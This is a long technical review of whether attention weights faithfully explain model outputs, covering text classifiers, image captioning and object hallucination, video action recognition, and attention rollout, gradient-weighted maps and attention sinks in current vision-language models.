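Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the comparison with gradients but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and altered them separately for each text. No single model had produced all the alternative maps, so they were not an alternative explanation of how a model works. The search was also very easy, because the average film review in the dataset has 179 words, which gives 179 weights to adjust while keeping only the probability of a positive review steady.

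They added that attention could provide *an* explanation without providing *the* explanation, so finding a second map doesn't make the first one false.

Their own experiments covered six of the two-way classification tasks. They trained models with all attention weights fixed to be equal, which lowered the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 as a perfect score) from 0.902 to 0.879 on the film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one set of news articles. They argued that a task where attention adds so little can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's decisions, and dropped the two news datasets. They also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to measure how much the maps vary by chance. For reports that did not record diabetes, the maps varied so much that the adversarial ones looked less remarkable.

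They then trained a proper adversary, a complete model that learned to match the original model's outputs while keeping its attention weights as far away as possible. Its loss for each text was

(difference in outputs) − λ × (difference in attention weights),

where λ sets how hard training pushes the weights apart. This worked on all four remaining tasks. The film-review adversary scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with an average divergence of 0.405 between their weights. But Jain and Wallace's method had found more extreme maps for the same change in output, so it had exaggerated how freely the weights can move.

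In the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, without context. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this model. The table gives its F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences (SST) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
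| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than equal weights on every task. The adversary's weights worked worse than equal weights on both film tasks but better on the other two, and on anaemia they matched the original weights.

This is good evidence that trained attention weights are not arbitrary, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves say the weights capture a measure of word importance that does not depend on the model, whereas faithfulness is about one particular model. A map could mark words that are informative in general even if the LSTM reached its answer some other way. Likewise, the adversary's weights may be useless to a model without context even though the adversary multiplies its own vectors by them.

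Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that the existence of adversarial attention weights should make people hesitate to treat attention as the one faithful account of a decision, but that it does not invalidate work that uses attention to offer plausible reasons.

### What an unchanged output proves

Suppose someone claims that a model classified a review as negative because it put a high weight on "waste". One natural reading is that moving that weight to other words would have changed the answer. If shuffling the weights leaves the answer the same, that reading is false.

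The model may still have used the word "waste". The LSTM has already mixed information about "waste" into the vectors of the words around it, including "was", so the adversarial map may pass that information to the final layer. Altering the weights tests only whether it matters where the weight falls. To find out whether the model needed the word, we have to delete it from the review.

The highlighted item can still have contributed to the output even if different weights would have produced the same output. In the frisbee example, the head supplied 0.61 of the 0.69 that represents fur, although the back could have supplied it instead. The original map correctly shows which numbers the model added up, and the swapped map does not. Neither map shows that the word depended on fur.

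If the output does change, that is not conclusive either. The change shows that the weights have an effect, but shuffling them can produce a context vector unlike any in training, so the new output may be poor evidence of how the model handles ordinary inputs.

The dispute is partly about what counts as a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identified, but did not endorse, three assumptions behind existing tests.

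| Assumption | What it implies for attention | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two models give the same outputs only if they reason in the same way | A trained adversary with a different map counts against attention | Different methods can reach the same answers |
| A model gives similar outputs for similar inputs only if it reasons similarly | Very different maps for the same text and output count against attention | The model may have two sufficient grounds for one answer |
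| Each part of the input contributes independently | Removing the brightest parts should change the output most | If the head and the back are each enough for "dog", removing either one changes nothing |

Jacovi and Goldberg placed Jain and Wallace's argument mainly under the second assumption and Wiegreffe and Pinter's under the first. So the two sides could agree about most of the results and still disagree about attention. The text experiments partly provide the graded judgement that Jacovi and Goldberg preferred, because they show that the type of encoder matters and that the weights mean more when a few words determine the answer.

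Later theoretical work has not settled the dispute. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) finds no definitive theoretical support for either side. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) argue that the formal arguments against attention as an explanation are incorrect. They isolate the component of the attention weights that affects the output, which they call efficient attention, and report that it gives necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in language tasks that need context. In the frisbee example, that component would presumably be the combined 69% on the head and the back, since how it is split between them doesn't change the word.

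### Making the weights matter

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, measured how close text classifiers come to the equal-vector case. In these classifiers, the final layer is linear, so the score before the last squashing step is

W Σᵢ αᵢ hᵢ + b = Σᵢ αᵢ (W hᵢ + b),

where hᵢ is the vector of word i. The score is therefore a weighted average of the scores that each word would produce if it had all the weight. If those scores are nearly the same, the weights can't matter much.

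In an ordinary LSTM classifier, changing the attention weights often had little effect on the output. In one printed example, most words, even those with no bearing on the answer, would have produced almost the same probability as the full sentence if given all the weight. For the news articles, putting all the weight on a single word gave the correct class an average probability of 0.887, where 0.5 would be neutral.

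Tutek and Šnajder then changed the training so that each word's vector kept more information about the word itself. One version adds a penalty for the distance between the word's vector before and after the LSTM. The average probability for the news articles fell to 0.615, so fewer words were enough on their own to determine the answer. The weights also mattered more. On film reviews, shuffling them lowered the ordinary model's F1 score by 13.4 points, from 88.3, and the penalized model's by 43.3 points, from 87.1. Without shuffling, the penalty lowered the score by only 1.2 points.

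This makes the weights necessary for the answer, which removes one objection to reading them as an explanation. It doesn't show that the highest weight marks the word that mattered most, and Tutek and Šnajder did not claim that their remedy was sufficient. In preliminary tests, they also found that adding layers made the output depend less on the weights. Shuffling the weights of an ordinary model on film reviews lowered its score by 13.4 points with one LSTM layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three.

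Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained the weights directly on words that people had marked as the reason for a label, such as "respect" in "I respect my collaborator". A match with the human marks therefore proves little, as with captioning models trained on boxes, so they added a test based on the model's output. They hid each word in turn to find the one whose absence most reduced the model's confidence, then counted how many words a reader would have to check, from the highest weight down, before reaching it.

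On one of the tasks, ordinary attention did badly on this test and the trained attention did better. Performance on the tasks themselves rose by 4 to 8 points. Training on human reasons can therefore make a map more faithful as well as more plausible, at least for sentences in which one or two words determine the answer. It might help less with photographs, where many regions can support the same word.

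### From text to images

In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) applied a different kind of test to inputs that included images. Attention weights are never negative, so they can't show whether a part of the input supports the answer or counts against it. The test removes the part with the highest weight and checks whether the model's confidence in its answer falls. If the confidence rises, that part was counting against the answer, and the test records a violation.

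The image data came from two sets of questions about photographs, VQA 2.0 and GQA, and included no captioning or video. One of the four image models attended to a grid, as Xu and colleagues' model does, and the others attended to detected objects. In the two image models that were transformers, raw attention weights broke the rule in 45.4% of cases, and randomly assigned weights in 46.8%. So the weight on the top item gave almost no information about whether the item helped or hurt.

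In a comparison on VQA 2.0, multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut the violations from 40% to 6%. A version designed for transformers, which combines weights and gradients across all layers, still had violations in 21.2% of cases.

These percentages probably overstate the problem a little. The test counts any rise in confidence as a violation, however small, so when the removed item hardly matters, the result is nearly random. Still, the basic point applies to captioning. In Xu and colleagues' formula for the next word, a region's direct contribution to the score of "frisbee" depends on its vector as well as its weight, and it can be negative, so a bright patch might mark a region that made "frisbee" less likely.

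The equal-vector argument also applies to image models, because it is only algebra. The experimental results apply less directly. VGG's region vectors mix information from a limited neighbourhood, so they are more like the vectors from convolutional text encoders, for which the weights meant more, than those from LSTMs. GoogLeNet's vectors cover a much wider area, which makes them more like an LSTM's.

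A film-review classifier also produces only one number, whereas a captioning model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. This makes it much harder to find new weights that preserve the captioning model's whole output. Wiegreffe and Pinter noted that random shuffling succeeded least in the question-answering task on news articles, the most open-ended of Jain and Wallace's tasks. For the same reason, Serrano and Smith warned against applying their own test to tasks such as translation, where almost any removal might change the chosen word.

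On the other hand, a text classifier of this kind receives the text only through the weighted average, while a captioning model also has the previous word and a memory initialized with a summary of the whole picture. A word in the caption could therefore stay the same when the weights change, either because the model needed no particular region to choose it or because the model already had the information. To distinguish these cases, researchers need to test captioning models by changing the picture as well as the weights.

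## Do captioning and video models rely on the regions they highlight?

A model relies on a region if its output would have been different without that region. Attention maps are weak evidence of this reliance, partly because much of the information that determines a word reaches the output without going through the attention weights shown on that word's map.

### What reaches a word without appearing on its map

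In the model of Xu and colleagues, the attention map for the tenth word covers only one context vector. By then the LSTM's memory also contains information from the nine earlier context vectors, the earlier words, and an initial state computed from the whole image.

| Route | What it can bring to the word "frisbee" | A test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The words already written | "A man throwing a" makes "frisbee" likely whatever the picture shows | Change the earlier words and keep the picture |
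| The hidden state and memory | What the model took from the thrower's arm three words earlier | Cover the arm in the photograph, so that it is missing at every step |
| The starting state | An average of all 196 region vectors, including those on the frisbee | Cover the frisbee before the model computes the starting state |

Moving attention weight off the frisbee for one word therefore leaves two other ways for the picture to influence that word. Covering the frisbee in the photograph blocks all of them except the influence through the caption's earlier words.

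The video model of Sharma and colleagues has no earlier words to draw on, but it has the other two routes. It also averages its predictions over 30 frames in each block, so no single attention map corresponds to the final label.

### Maps from a model with no attention layer

A captioning model's hidden state can carry a lot of information about the image. In *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*, Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) built a captioning model without an attention layer and still obtained a saliency map for every word. An encoder LSTM reads 64 region vectors from Inception-v3, row by row from the top left corner, and a decoder LSTM writes the caption from the encoder's final state.

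To draw the map for a word, they keep the caption fixed and run the model again on one region vector at a time, with all the others removed. If the word then has probability qᵢ, region i gets the loss

log (1 / qᵢ).

Suppose the model gives "frisbee" a probability of 0.30 when it receives only the frisbee region and 0.01 when it receives only a patch of sky. The losses are 1.20 and 4.61. The method rescales the losses so that the smallest becomes 1 and the largest becomes 0.

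This test reverses masking by showing regions alone instead of covering them. If the dog's head and back are each enough for "dog", covering either one changes nothing, but showing each one alone marks both. However, "throwing" might need both the arm and the disc, and then neither would score well alone, although covering either would lower the score. A single region is also unlike anything the encoder received in training. Ramanishka and colleagues acknowledge that, because of the rescaling, words such as "a" and "is" can get sharply focused maps even when they have no source in the picture.

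The model without attention wrote captions about as good as those of soft attention models. Its METEOR score on Flickr30k was 18.3, against 18.5 for soft attention, and it was ahead by 1.0 and 0.5 points on two sets of video clips. Its attention correctness was 0.473, compared with 0.387 for soft attention and 0.433 for soft attention trained on boxes. Part of its lead in correctness may come from the newer convolutional network, and part from the rescaling, which sets the least useful region to zero.

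The maps did less well on a second measure, the "pointing game", which counts a hit if a map's brightest point falls inside the correct box. They hit 50.1% of the time, while always pointing at the centre of the picture hit 49.2%. They clearly beat the centre for animals (69.0% against 59.9%) but did worse for people (60.1% against 64.7%) and clothing. The comparison did not include soft attention.

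So a decoder can learn which image content goes with which word using its memory alone. A model with both a memory and an attention layer could do the same, and its attention maps would not show it.

### Tracing a word back through every route

Sun, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Image Captioning Models beyond Visualizing Attention*, aimed to trace all the routes from image to caption together. They trained two models on VGG's 14 by 14 feature map. One was Lu and colleagues' model with its visual sentinel, and the other combined the sentinel with Anderson and colleagues' two LSTMs. Both models also feed the LSTM an averaged image vector with every word, which gives image information another route that bypasses the attention map.

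Their main tool was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the score of the chosen word and passes that score backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the inputs according to how much each one contributed. If a layer computes y = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b and y has relevance R, input i receives

Rᵢ = R · wᵢxᵢ / (y + ε sign(y)),

where the small number ε keeps the division from blowing up when y is near zero. If the hidden state adds 3 to the score of "frisbee" and the context vector adds 1, the hidden state gets three quarters of the relevance. An input that lowered the score gets negative relevance, which attention weights can't express.

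At the attention layer, Sun and colleagues treat the attention weights as fixed multipliers. In the four-region example, the first number in the context vector for "dog" was 0.69, with 0.61 from the dog's head and 0.08 from its back. The head therefore receives 88% of that number's relevance and the back 12%. The method passes the rest of the relevance back through the LSTM to each earlier word and glimpse. It then adds up everything that reaches the region vectors and continues through VGG to the pixels. The result is a map of the image and a score for every preceding word.

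Because LRP holds the attention weights fixed, it misses the influence of earlier words on which regions get high weights. It also assigns no relevance to the LSTM's gates.

The other tool was Grad-CAM, a saliency method. It computes how a small change in each number of the feature map would change the word's score, then adds up these gradients over all positions to get one weight for each of the 512 features. To score a region, it multiplies each of the region's 512 numbers by the matching weight and adds the results. Regions with identical vectors therefore always get identical scores. If the weight for fur is 2, the dog's head and back both score 2, although the model gave them 61% and 8% of its attention. The method shows where useful content is, but not how much of it the model took from each place. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this coarse map by a pixel-level gradient map to add detail.

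#### Covering the picture and deleting words

Sun and colleagues compared LRP, Guided Grad-CAM and attention maps on a photograph that their model had captioned "a businessman in a suit and tie". For "suit", LRP and Guided Grad-CAM highlighted the shoulder, collar and tie knot, while the attention weight was scattered over the sleeves and chest. When they painted the upper part of the picture white to match its background, the model no longer produced "suit" and misidentified what was left as a jacket. It still produced "suit" when they painted over the lower part instead.

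The regions that mattered here were the ones the saliency methods had marked. But this evidence comes from one picture, and Sun and colleagues called it anecdotal.

They tested the word scores over a whole test set, using words that should depend mostly on grammar. For each of the 662 uses of "is" in the generated captions, they deleted the highest-scoring preceding word and measured how far the probability of "is" fell. For the 251 uses of "are", they deleted the two highest-scoring words.

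| Deleted words chosen by | Average fall in probability, "is" | Average fall in probability, "are" |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Gradients | −0.006 | 0.0002 |
| Chance | −0.13 | −0.08 |

LRP did best, but its fall was only 0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.07. Deleting a random word made "is" more likely, so the broken sentences this test creates may be a poor guide to how the model handles normal ones. Sun and colleagues suggested that the falls were small because the model could also predict the word from the picture. That would fit their finding that the image maps for "is" highlighted the dog in "a dog is".

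They also measured attention correctness for 5,786 object words that the model had got right on COCO. Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and LRP all put a larger share of their scores inside the object's box than attention did, and Guided Grad-CAM did best. This measures plausibility, and it favors finer maps because a 14 by 14 grid can't follow an object's outline. Guided Grad-CAM also fails sanity checks, which test whether a saliency map changes when the model's parameters do, so it can outline objects well without explaining the model well.

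The maps that Sun and colleagues drew from negative scores alone do bear on faithfulness. LRP's negative scores fell mostly outside the objects, as they should if negative relevance marks evidence against the word. Guided Grad-CAM's fell on the objects about as well as its positive scores did, so the sign of its scores carries no meaning.

### Objects that are not in the picture

When a captioning model names an object that isn't in the photograph, the word can't have come from that object. Researchers call this object hallucination and can use it to study what a word depends on without altering the model.

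*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced a measure called CHAIR. It checks each caption for 80 kinds of COCO object, including synonyms such as "player" for "person", and counts an object as invented if it appears neither in the human captions nor among the objects outlined in the image. CHAIR can be reported as the share of mentioned objects that are invented or as the share of captions with at least one invented object. Across the models tested, 7.4% to 17.7% of captions contained an invented object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies CHAIR to long, detailed image descriptions.

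Captions from attention models contained fewer invented objects than captions from models without attention. To find out why, Rohrbach and colleagues took the grid version of Anderson and colleagues' model and removed its components one after another.

| Version of the model | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Soft attention over the feature map | 103.4 | 10.8 |
| Equal weights instead of attention | 99.7 | 14.2 |
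| One ready-made image vector instead of the feature map | 81.3 | 25.7 |
| The same, with one LSTM instead of two | 80.2 | 25.7 |
| The same, with the image supplied only at the start | 85.1 | 23.6 |

The first two rows give the comparison missing from the test by Rennie and colleagues, because both models receive image information at every word. Learned weights raised the CIDEr score by 3.7 points and prevented an invented object in about 3 captions out of 100. Replacing the feature map did much more harm. Rohrbach and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit credited to attention came from access to the feature map. They attributed this to the map's spatial detail, but the equal-weights model also averages over the locations. Unlike the next model, it applies a learned transformation to each region vector before averaging, which may be the real source of the gain.

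Training attention models on CIDEr made them invent objects more often. In Anderson and colleagues' grid model, it raised the CIDEr score from 107.6 to 117.2, but also raised the share of captions with invented objects from 8.4% to 13.6%. A caption can score well on CIDEr by matching many phrases in the human captions and still mention an object that isn't in the image.

#### Language habits or misread images

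A captioning model may name an object that isn't in the image because it misreads the image or because the word often follows the preceding words. Rohrbach and colleagues trained two models to distinguish these causes. One predicts objects from the image alone, and the other predicts the next word from the preceding words alone. In one example, a captioning model described a plate of broccoli as having "a fork". The image model's top guesses were bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the language model's were fork, spoon and bowl, so the error matches the language model's predictions.

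Models that invented fewer objects tended to make errors consistent with the image model's predictions, while the errors of models that invented more were consistent with the language model's. In the one model tracked through training, errors were consistent with the language model early on and the image model later, as if it had learned to write fluently before it learned to use the picture. When the test images contained pairs of objects that never appeared together in training, invented objects became more common (from 8.4% to 11.3% of captions for the grid model) and the errors were less consistent with the image model.

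Agreement with the language model doesn't prove that language caused an error, since the image can suggest the same object, as a table laid for dinner suggests forks. But the pattern of errors also suggests that language played a part. Invented objects appeared late in the caption, at the sixth word of nine on average. "Dining table" was the most common invented object for nearly all the models and often followed "sitting" or "top", and "sink" often followed "kitchen".

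The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which Rohrbach and colleagues barred the model from naming any COCO object that was absent from the image, so that it had to choose another word, and compared the rest of the caption with the original. The later words differed 47.3% of the time. The photograph was the same in both runs, so the change came through the words already written. One invented object could lead to another, and the model sometimes added an invented frisbee after an invented dog.

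#### Can an explanation expose an invented word?

Attention gives little warning when a captioning model names an object that isn't in the picture, because the weights always sum to 1 and some part of the picture is always bright. Sun and colleagues checked this on Flickr30k with 816 correct and 766 invented uses of common object words. They scored each word by the average value of its image map and calculated the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct word scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

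| Score for each word | AUC |
|---|---|
| LRP, highest value in the map | 0.66 |
| LRP, average | 0.64 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, average ignoring signs | 0.58 |
| Attention, average | 0.51 |
| Share of the weight on the visual sentinel | 0.47 |
| Guided Grad-CAM, average | 0.42 |

Attention could hardly have scored better than 0.5, because 196 weights that sum to 1 average 1/196 for every word, correct or invented. Only the resizing and rescaling of the maps could have changed the score. A fairer test would have used the largest weight, or how concentrated the weights were. LRP's 0.66 is better than chance, but a user who relied on it to catch invented words would often be wrong. In a later version of the work, which used 20 object words instead of nine, Sun and colleagues found LRP only slightly better than the share of weight that the sentinel model gave the image, and described its ability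 to recognise invented words as weak.

LRP was more useful for diagnosing single cases. In one caption that mentioned a shirt not present in the image, the image relevance was negative and the support for "shirt" came from earlier words. This happened because the word is common in the training data, where it occurs in the captions of 7,078 of the 29,000 images. In the model's test captions, 65% of the mentions of "shirt" were wrong. When the model invented a "cellphone" in another caption, LRP highlighted the edges of a hand and a cup, which together resemble a phone. The attention weight was spread over the person in that picture and did not reveal the confusion.

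Sun and colleagues also used relevance in training. They trained the model for one more epoch (one pass through the training data) while multiplying each feature before the final layer by a number between 0 and 2, above 1 if the feature had supported the word and below 1 if it had opposed it. On Flickr30k this raised the precision of common object words in all eight models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. On COCO it helped five of the eight, and scores for whole captions barely moved. The consistent gain on Flickr30k is some evidence that the relevance scores track what the models use, though precision could have risen for other reasons.

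### Correcting a video model by moving its weights

Sharma and colleagues tested the effect of the attention weights on a soccer-juggling clip that their model had mislabelled. Without changing the picture, they optimised only the location softmax until the label was right, and the weight moved to the player's legs.

Because the rest of the model was frozen, its LSTM layers and classifier must already have been able to recognise juggling from a suitable series of context vectors. An attention map alone could not have shown that selecting different regions was enough to correct the mistake on this clip.

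The search doesn't show whether the white lines of the field caused the original mistake. Even when random parameters moved attention weight elsewhere, the lines were still in the picture and could have affected the answer through the starting state or through the weight that remained on them. Painting them out would have tested this.

The model may not normally use the legs to recognise juggling, either. Sharma and colleagues kept the first map that gave the right label, and other maps might have worked as well. A useful control would have been to search in the same way for a map that produced a wrong label, such as "diving". If that had been just as easy, finding a map for the correct label would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. The evidence would be much stronger if the search ended on a sensible region only for the correct label.

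### Does the background give the action away?

A video model can also identify an action correctly without using the movement. The correct answers that Sharma and colleagues attributed to the setting would be examples of scene bias, which means recognising an action by the place where it usually happens.

Models can do well on some datasets without following movement, as Sharma and colleagues' frame-by-frame classifier did on UCF-11 and TimeSformer did on Kinetics-400. But a single frame contains the person's pose and equipment as well as the setting, so neither result shows that the background alone is enough to recognize the action.

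To test whether a model recognizes actions from the people or from the background, researchers would have to paint the people out of every training and test clip and measure how often the model still names the action. They would then have to repeat the test with the people kept and the background removed. Sharma and colleagues ran neither experiment, and their attention maps can't replace them, because a context vector drawn mostly from the court may still contain enough information about the players to identify the action.

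Clips in which the setting and the action don't match offer an easier check. Sharma and colleagues' model classified soccer on a blue basketball floor as "diving". Similarly, Ramanishka and colleagues' model captioned a video of a skier "a woman is skating on the snow". When they tested one frame or one region at a time, they found that the word "skating" depended mostly on areas of snow and hardly on the skier, which they thought could explain the mistake. Both are single examples. A test set of such clips, like the captioning test with unfamiliar pairs of objects, would show how often the setting overrides the action.

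## What happens to attention maps in models with many attention layers?

The captioning model of Xu and colleagues computes one attention map per word, while a current vision-language model computes hundreds or thousands. Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has roughly 1,100 attention heads, and each computes its own weights over the image at every step. To draw a single attention map for the word "frisbee", a researcher has to choose one of these maps or combine them.

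### Many heads and mixed vectors

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. A language model then processes these vectors in one sequence with the vectors of the text tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Leaving out some rescaling, each layer updates the vector xᵢ of token i in two steps:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σₕ Oₕ Σⱼ αₕᵢⱼ Vₕ xⱼ

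xᵢ ← xᵢ + MLP(xᵢ)

Here αₕᵢⱼ is the weight that head h gives token j, Vₕ and Oₕ are learned matrices, and the MLP is a small network that processes each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the old vector. This residual connection carries information past the attention heads in every layer.

A region vector in VGG can depend only on a square of the image 252 pixels wide. In a vision transformer, a patch can attend to the whole image from the first layer, so by layer 20 the vector at the frisbee's position may also contain a lot of information about the thrower and the grass. An attention weight on that vector applies to all of this information. The experiments on text classifiers found that weights are a poorer guide to a model's decisions when the encoder mixes information between words, as a transformer does in every layer.

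### Attention rollout

In 2020 Abnar and Zuidema proposed a way to undo some of the mixing, in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*. Their attention rollout follows every path from an input to a later token and multiplies the weights along it. For each layer l, it averages the heads into one matrix Aₗ, in which row i holds token i's weights over all the tokens. It adds the identity matrix I to stand for the residual connection, then multiplies the layers together:

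Ãₗ = ½ Aₗ + ½ I

Rₗ = Ãₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

Row i of the result gives the share of each input in token i, and the shares sum to 1.

Suppose a picture has two patches, frisbee and grass, and the model predicts the next word from a single text token. In layer 1, the grass patch puts 0.8 of its attention weight on the frisbee patch and 0.2 on itself, while the frisbee patch and the text token attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the text token puts 0.1 on the frisbee patch, 0.7 on the grass patch and 0.2 on itself. A map of layer 2 alone is seven times as bright on the grass as on the frisbee.

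Mixing in the identity matrix changes the grass patch's row in layer 1 to (0.4, 0.6, 0) and the text token's row in layer 2 to (0.05, 0.35, 0.6). The frisbee's share in the text token is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.19, and the grass's share is 0.35 × 0.6 = 0.21. The two shares are almost equal because much of the information the text token received from the grass position had come from the frisbee.

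In text models, Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients and with the effect of removing words better than raw weights did. But rollout only approximates the computation. It assumes that the old vector always supplies half of the new one, and it ignores the MLPs and the matrices Vₕ and Oₕ. It also gives the same map for every word the model might have predicted from that token, so it can't explain why the model preferred "frisbee" to "ball".

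### Weighting by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf addressed that last problem in 2021, in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. They start from the score of the word to be explained and compute its gradient with respect to every attention weight. They multiply each weight by its gradient, replace negative products with zero, and average over the heads:

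Āₗ = averageₕ [max(0, ∇Aₗₕ × Aₗₕ)]

Rₗ = Rₗ₋₁ + Āₗ Rₗ₋₁, with R₀ = I

The multiplication in the first line is elementwise. The rule in the second line applies to layers in which the tokens of one sequence attend to each other. Chefer and colleagues give further rules for models that process images and text separately.

In the same example, with one head per layer, suppose the gradient for "frisbee" is 2 for the text token's weight on the frisbee patch and 0.1 for its weight on the grass patch. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.2 and 0.07. In layer 1, suppose the grass patch's weight on the frisbee patch has a gradient of 0.5, so their product is 0.4, and all other products are zero. The frisbee then scores 0.2 + 0.07 × 0.4 = 0.228 and the grass 0.07. The frisbee is now the brighter patch, although the text token's weight on the grass is seven times as large.

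Without the negative products, the map can't show evidence against a word. A gradient also measures only the effect of a tiny change in a patch's weight, and a patch can matter even if that effect is very small.

### Attention sinks

Some patches, called attention sinks, get high weights from many tokens but contribute almost nothing to the output. Kang and colleagues reported in *See What You Are Told* (2025) that vision-language models consistently give high weights to certain image tokens unrelated to the text, and that removing those tokens did not hurt performance.

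A token's contribution to a head's output depends on its vector as well as its attention weight. Suppose a head gives 60% of its weight to a sink and 10% to a frisbee patch, and their vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 4 after multiplication by Vₕ. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.06 and the frisbee patch one of length 0.4, although the sink is six times as bright on the map.

An attention head must distribute its weight even when no patch contains useful information. A sink, which receives this weight, seems to serve the same purpose as the visual sentinel in Lu and colleagues' captioning model. But a sink is located on a patch of the image, so a reader can easily mistake its high weight for a sign that the patch's content is important.

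Some attention sinks hold information about the whole picture. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet and colleagues found that image encoders store this information in a few patches, mostly in plain background. If a patch of sky is bright in an attention map, the model may therefore be using it for a summary of the scene rather than for the sky itself.

Rollout can make the problem worse. Suppose every token gives 30% of its attention to one sink, and the sink attends only to itself. Rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally, so each layer moves 15% of a token's remaining attribution to the sink. After 36 layers, rollout would attribute 1 − 0.85³⁶, or 99.7%, of every token to the sink.

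### Deleting what the map highlights

*AnswerMap* (2026) compares these methods on a current model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a masking test. The test uses 400 questions about text in photographs (TextVQA) and 800 about objects and how they relate (GQA), and counts only those the model answered correctly. It reduces each map to an 8 by 8 grid, covers the parts of the image under the eight brightest cells with grey, and runs the model on the question again. It then records how often the answer changes.

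The paper adds a second test, in which the model points at an object described in words. This test measures the AUC, which here is the chance that the map ranks the cell the model pointed at above a random cell.

| Map | Agreement with the model's own pointing (AUC) | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.464 | 18.3 | 4.2 |
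| Attention rollout | 0.457 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Covering one cell at a time | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| The paper's own method | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

On TextVQA, deleting the cells with the most attention changed about twice as many answers as deleting random cells, but on GQA it changed fewer. Rollout was close to random on both, while the gradient-weighted maps did about four times as well as random. According to *AnswerMap*, raw attention has low pointing scores because most of its weight sits on sinks and so barely moves when the question changes.

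The paper introduces a rival method, so there was little reason to look for the best possible attention map. Its "best" layer is the one that agreed most with pointing, and another layer might have done better in the deletion test. The comparison also leaves out maps from single heads and maps with the sinks removed. Raw attention does not fail equally in every model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer was the strongest baseline, with an AUC of 0.634 for pointing.

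The paper's own method locates an object or text using the model's output probabilities rather than its attention weights. It divides the image into eight rows and eight columns and gives the model one strip at a time, along with a question about whether it contains the object or text. A cell's score is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 0.72. This takes 16 runs of the model, compared with 65 for covering the cells one by one.

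If the picture contains two matching objects, the method also highlights the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column. Because the method runs 16 new queries on the model, its map shows where the model can recognise something. Only the deletion test links those places to the original answer.

The same map helped identify when the model reported objects that weren't there. When asked whether named objects were present, the model answered "yes" 4,006 times, and 223 of those answers were wrong. The highest value in the map distinguished correct from incorrect "yes" answers with an AUC of 0.833. Sun and colleagues' best method reached 0.66 on an older captioning model, but the two tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

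### Does a sharp map mean a correct answer?

A compact bright patch in an attention map can make it look as if the model has found what it needs. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether answers are more often correct when the map is compact, using LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, which have 3 to 7 billion parameters.

For each layer, they averaged the attention weights over all heads and all the words of the answer. They then counted the separate clusters formed by the most attended patches and computed the map's entropy, which is high when the weight is spread out. Across 3,090 questions, the correlation between the number of extra clusters and a correct answer was 0.001 (95% interval −0.034 to 0.036). For entropy it was −0.012.

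For example, when PaliGemma was asked whether a dog was wearing a collar, it produced a concentrated attention map with a single cluster and wrongly answered "no".

The result rules out sharpness as a general sign of reliability, but it doesn't test whether attention to the right object is associated with correct answers, because neither measure records where the attention falls. A compact patch on a sink would count as good focus. About two thirds of the questions also involved counting or spatial relations. If a question asks how many birds are on a wire, a good map may well have a cluster for each bird.

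A classifier trained on 11 features of the attention maps predicted whether an answer was correct with 52 to 55% accuracy, hardly better than guessing. Another, trained on all 32 attention layers of LLaVA, reached an AUC of 0.725, while a simple classifier trained on LLaVA's hidden state at a single layer reached 0.956. So the attention weights carry some information about whether the answer is right, but a viewer couldn't read it off a heat map. The hidden state predicts correctness much better but doesn't identify any part of the picture.

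Mann and colleagues also examined where in the network the correct answer gains an advantage over the other candidates. At the layer where the image has the most effect, the MLPs contributed 48% to 82% of that gain, depending on the model. Even a perfect summary of every attention weight would omit this part of the computation.

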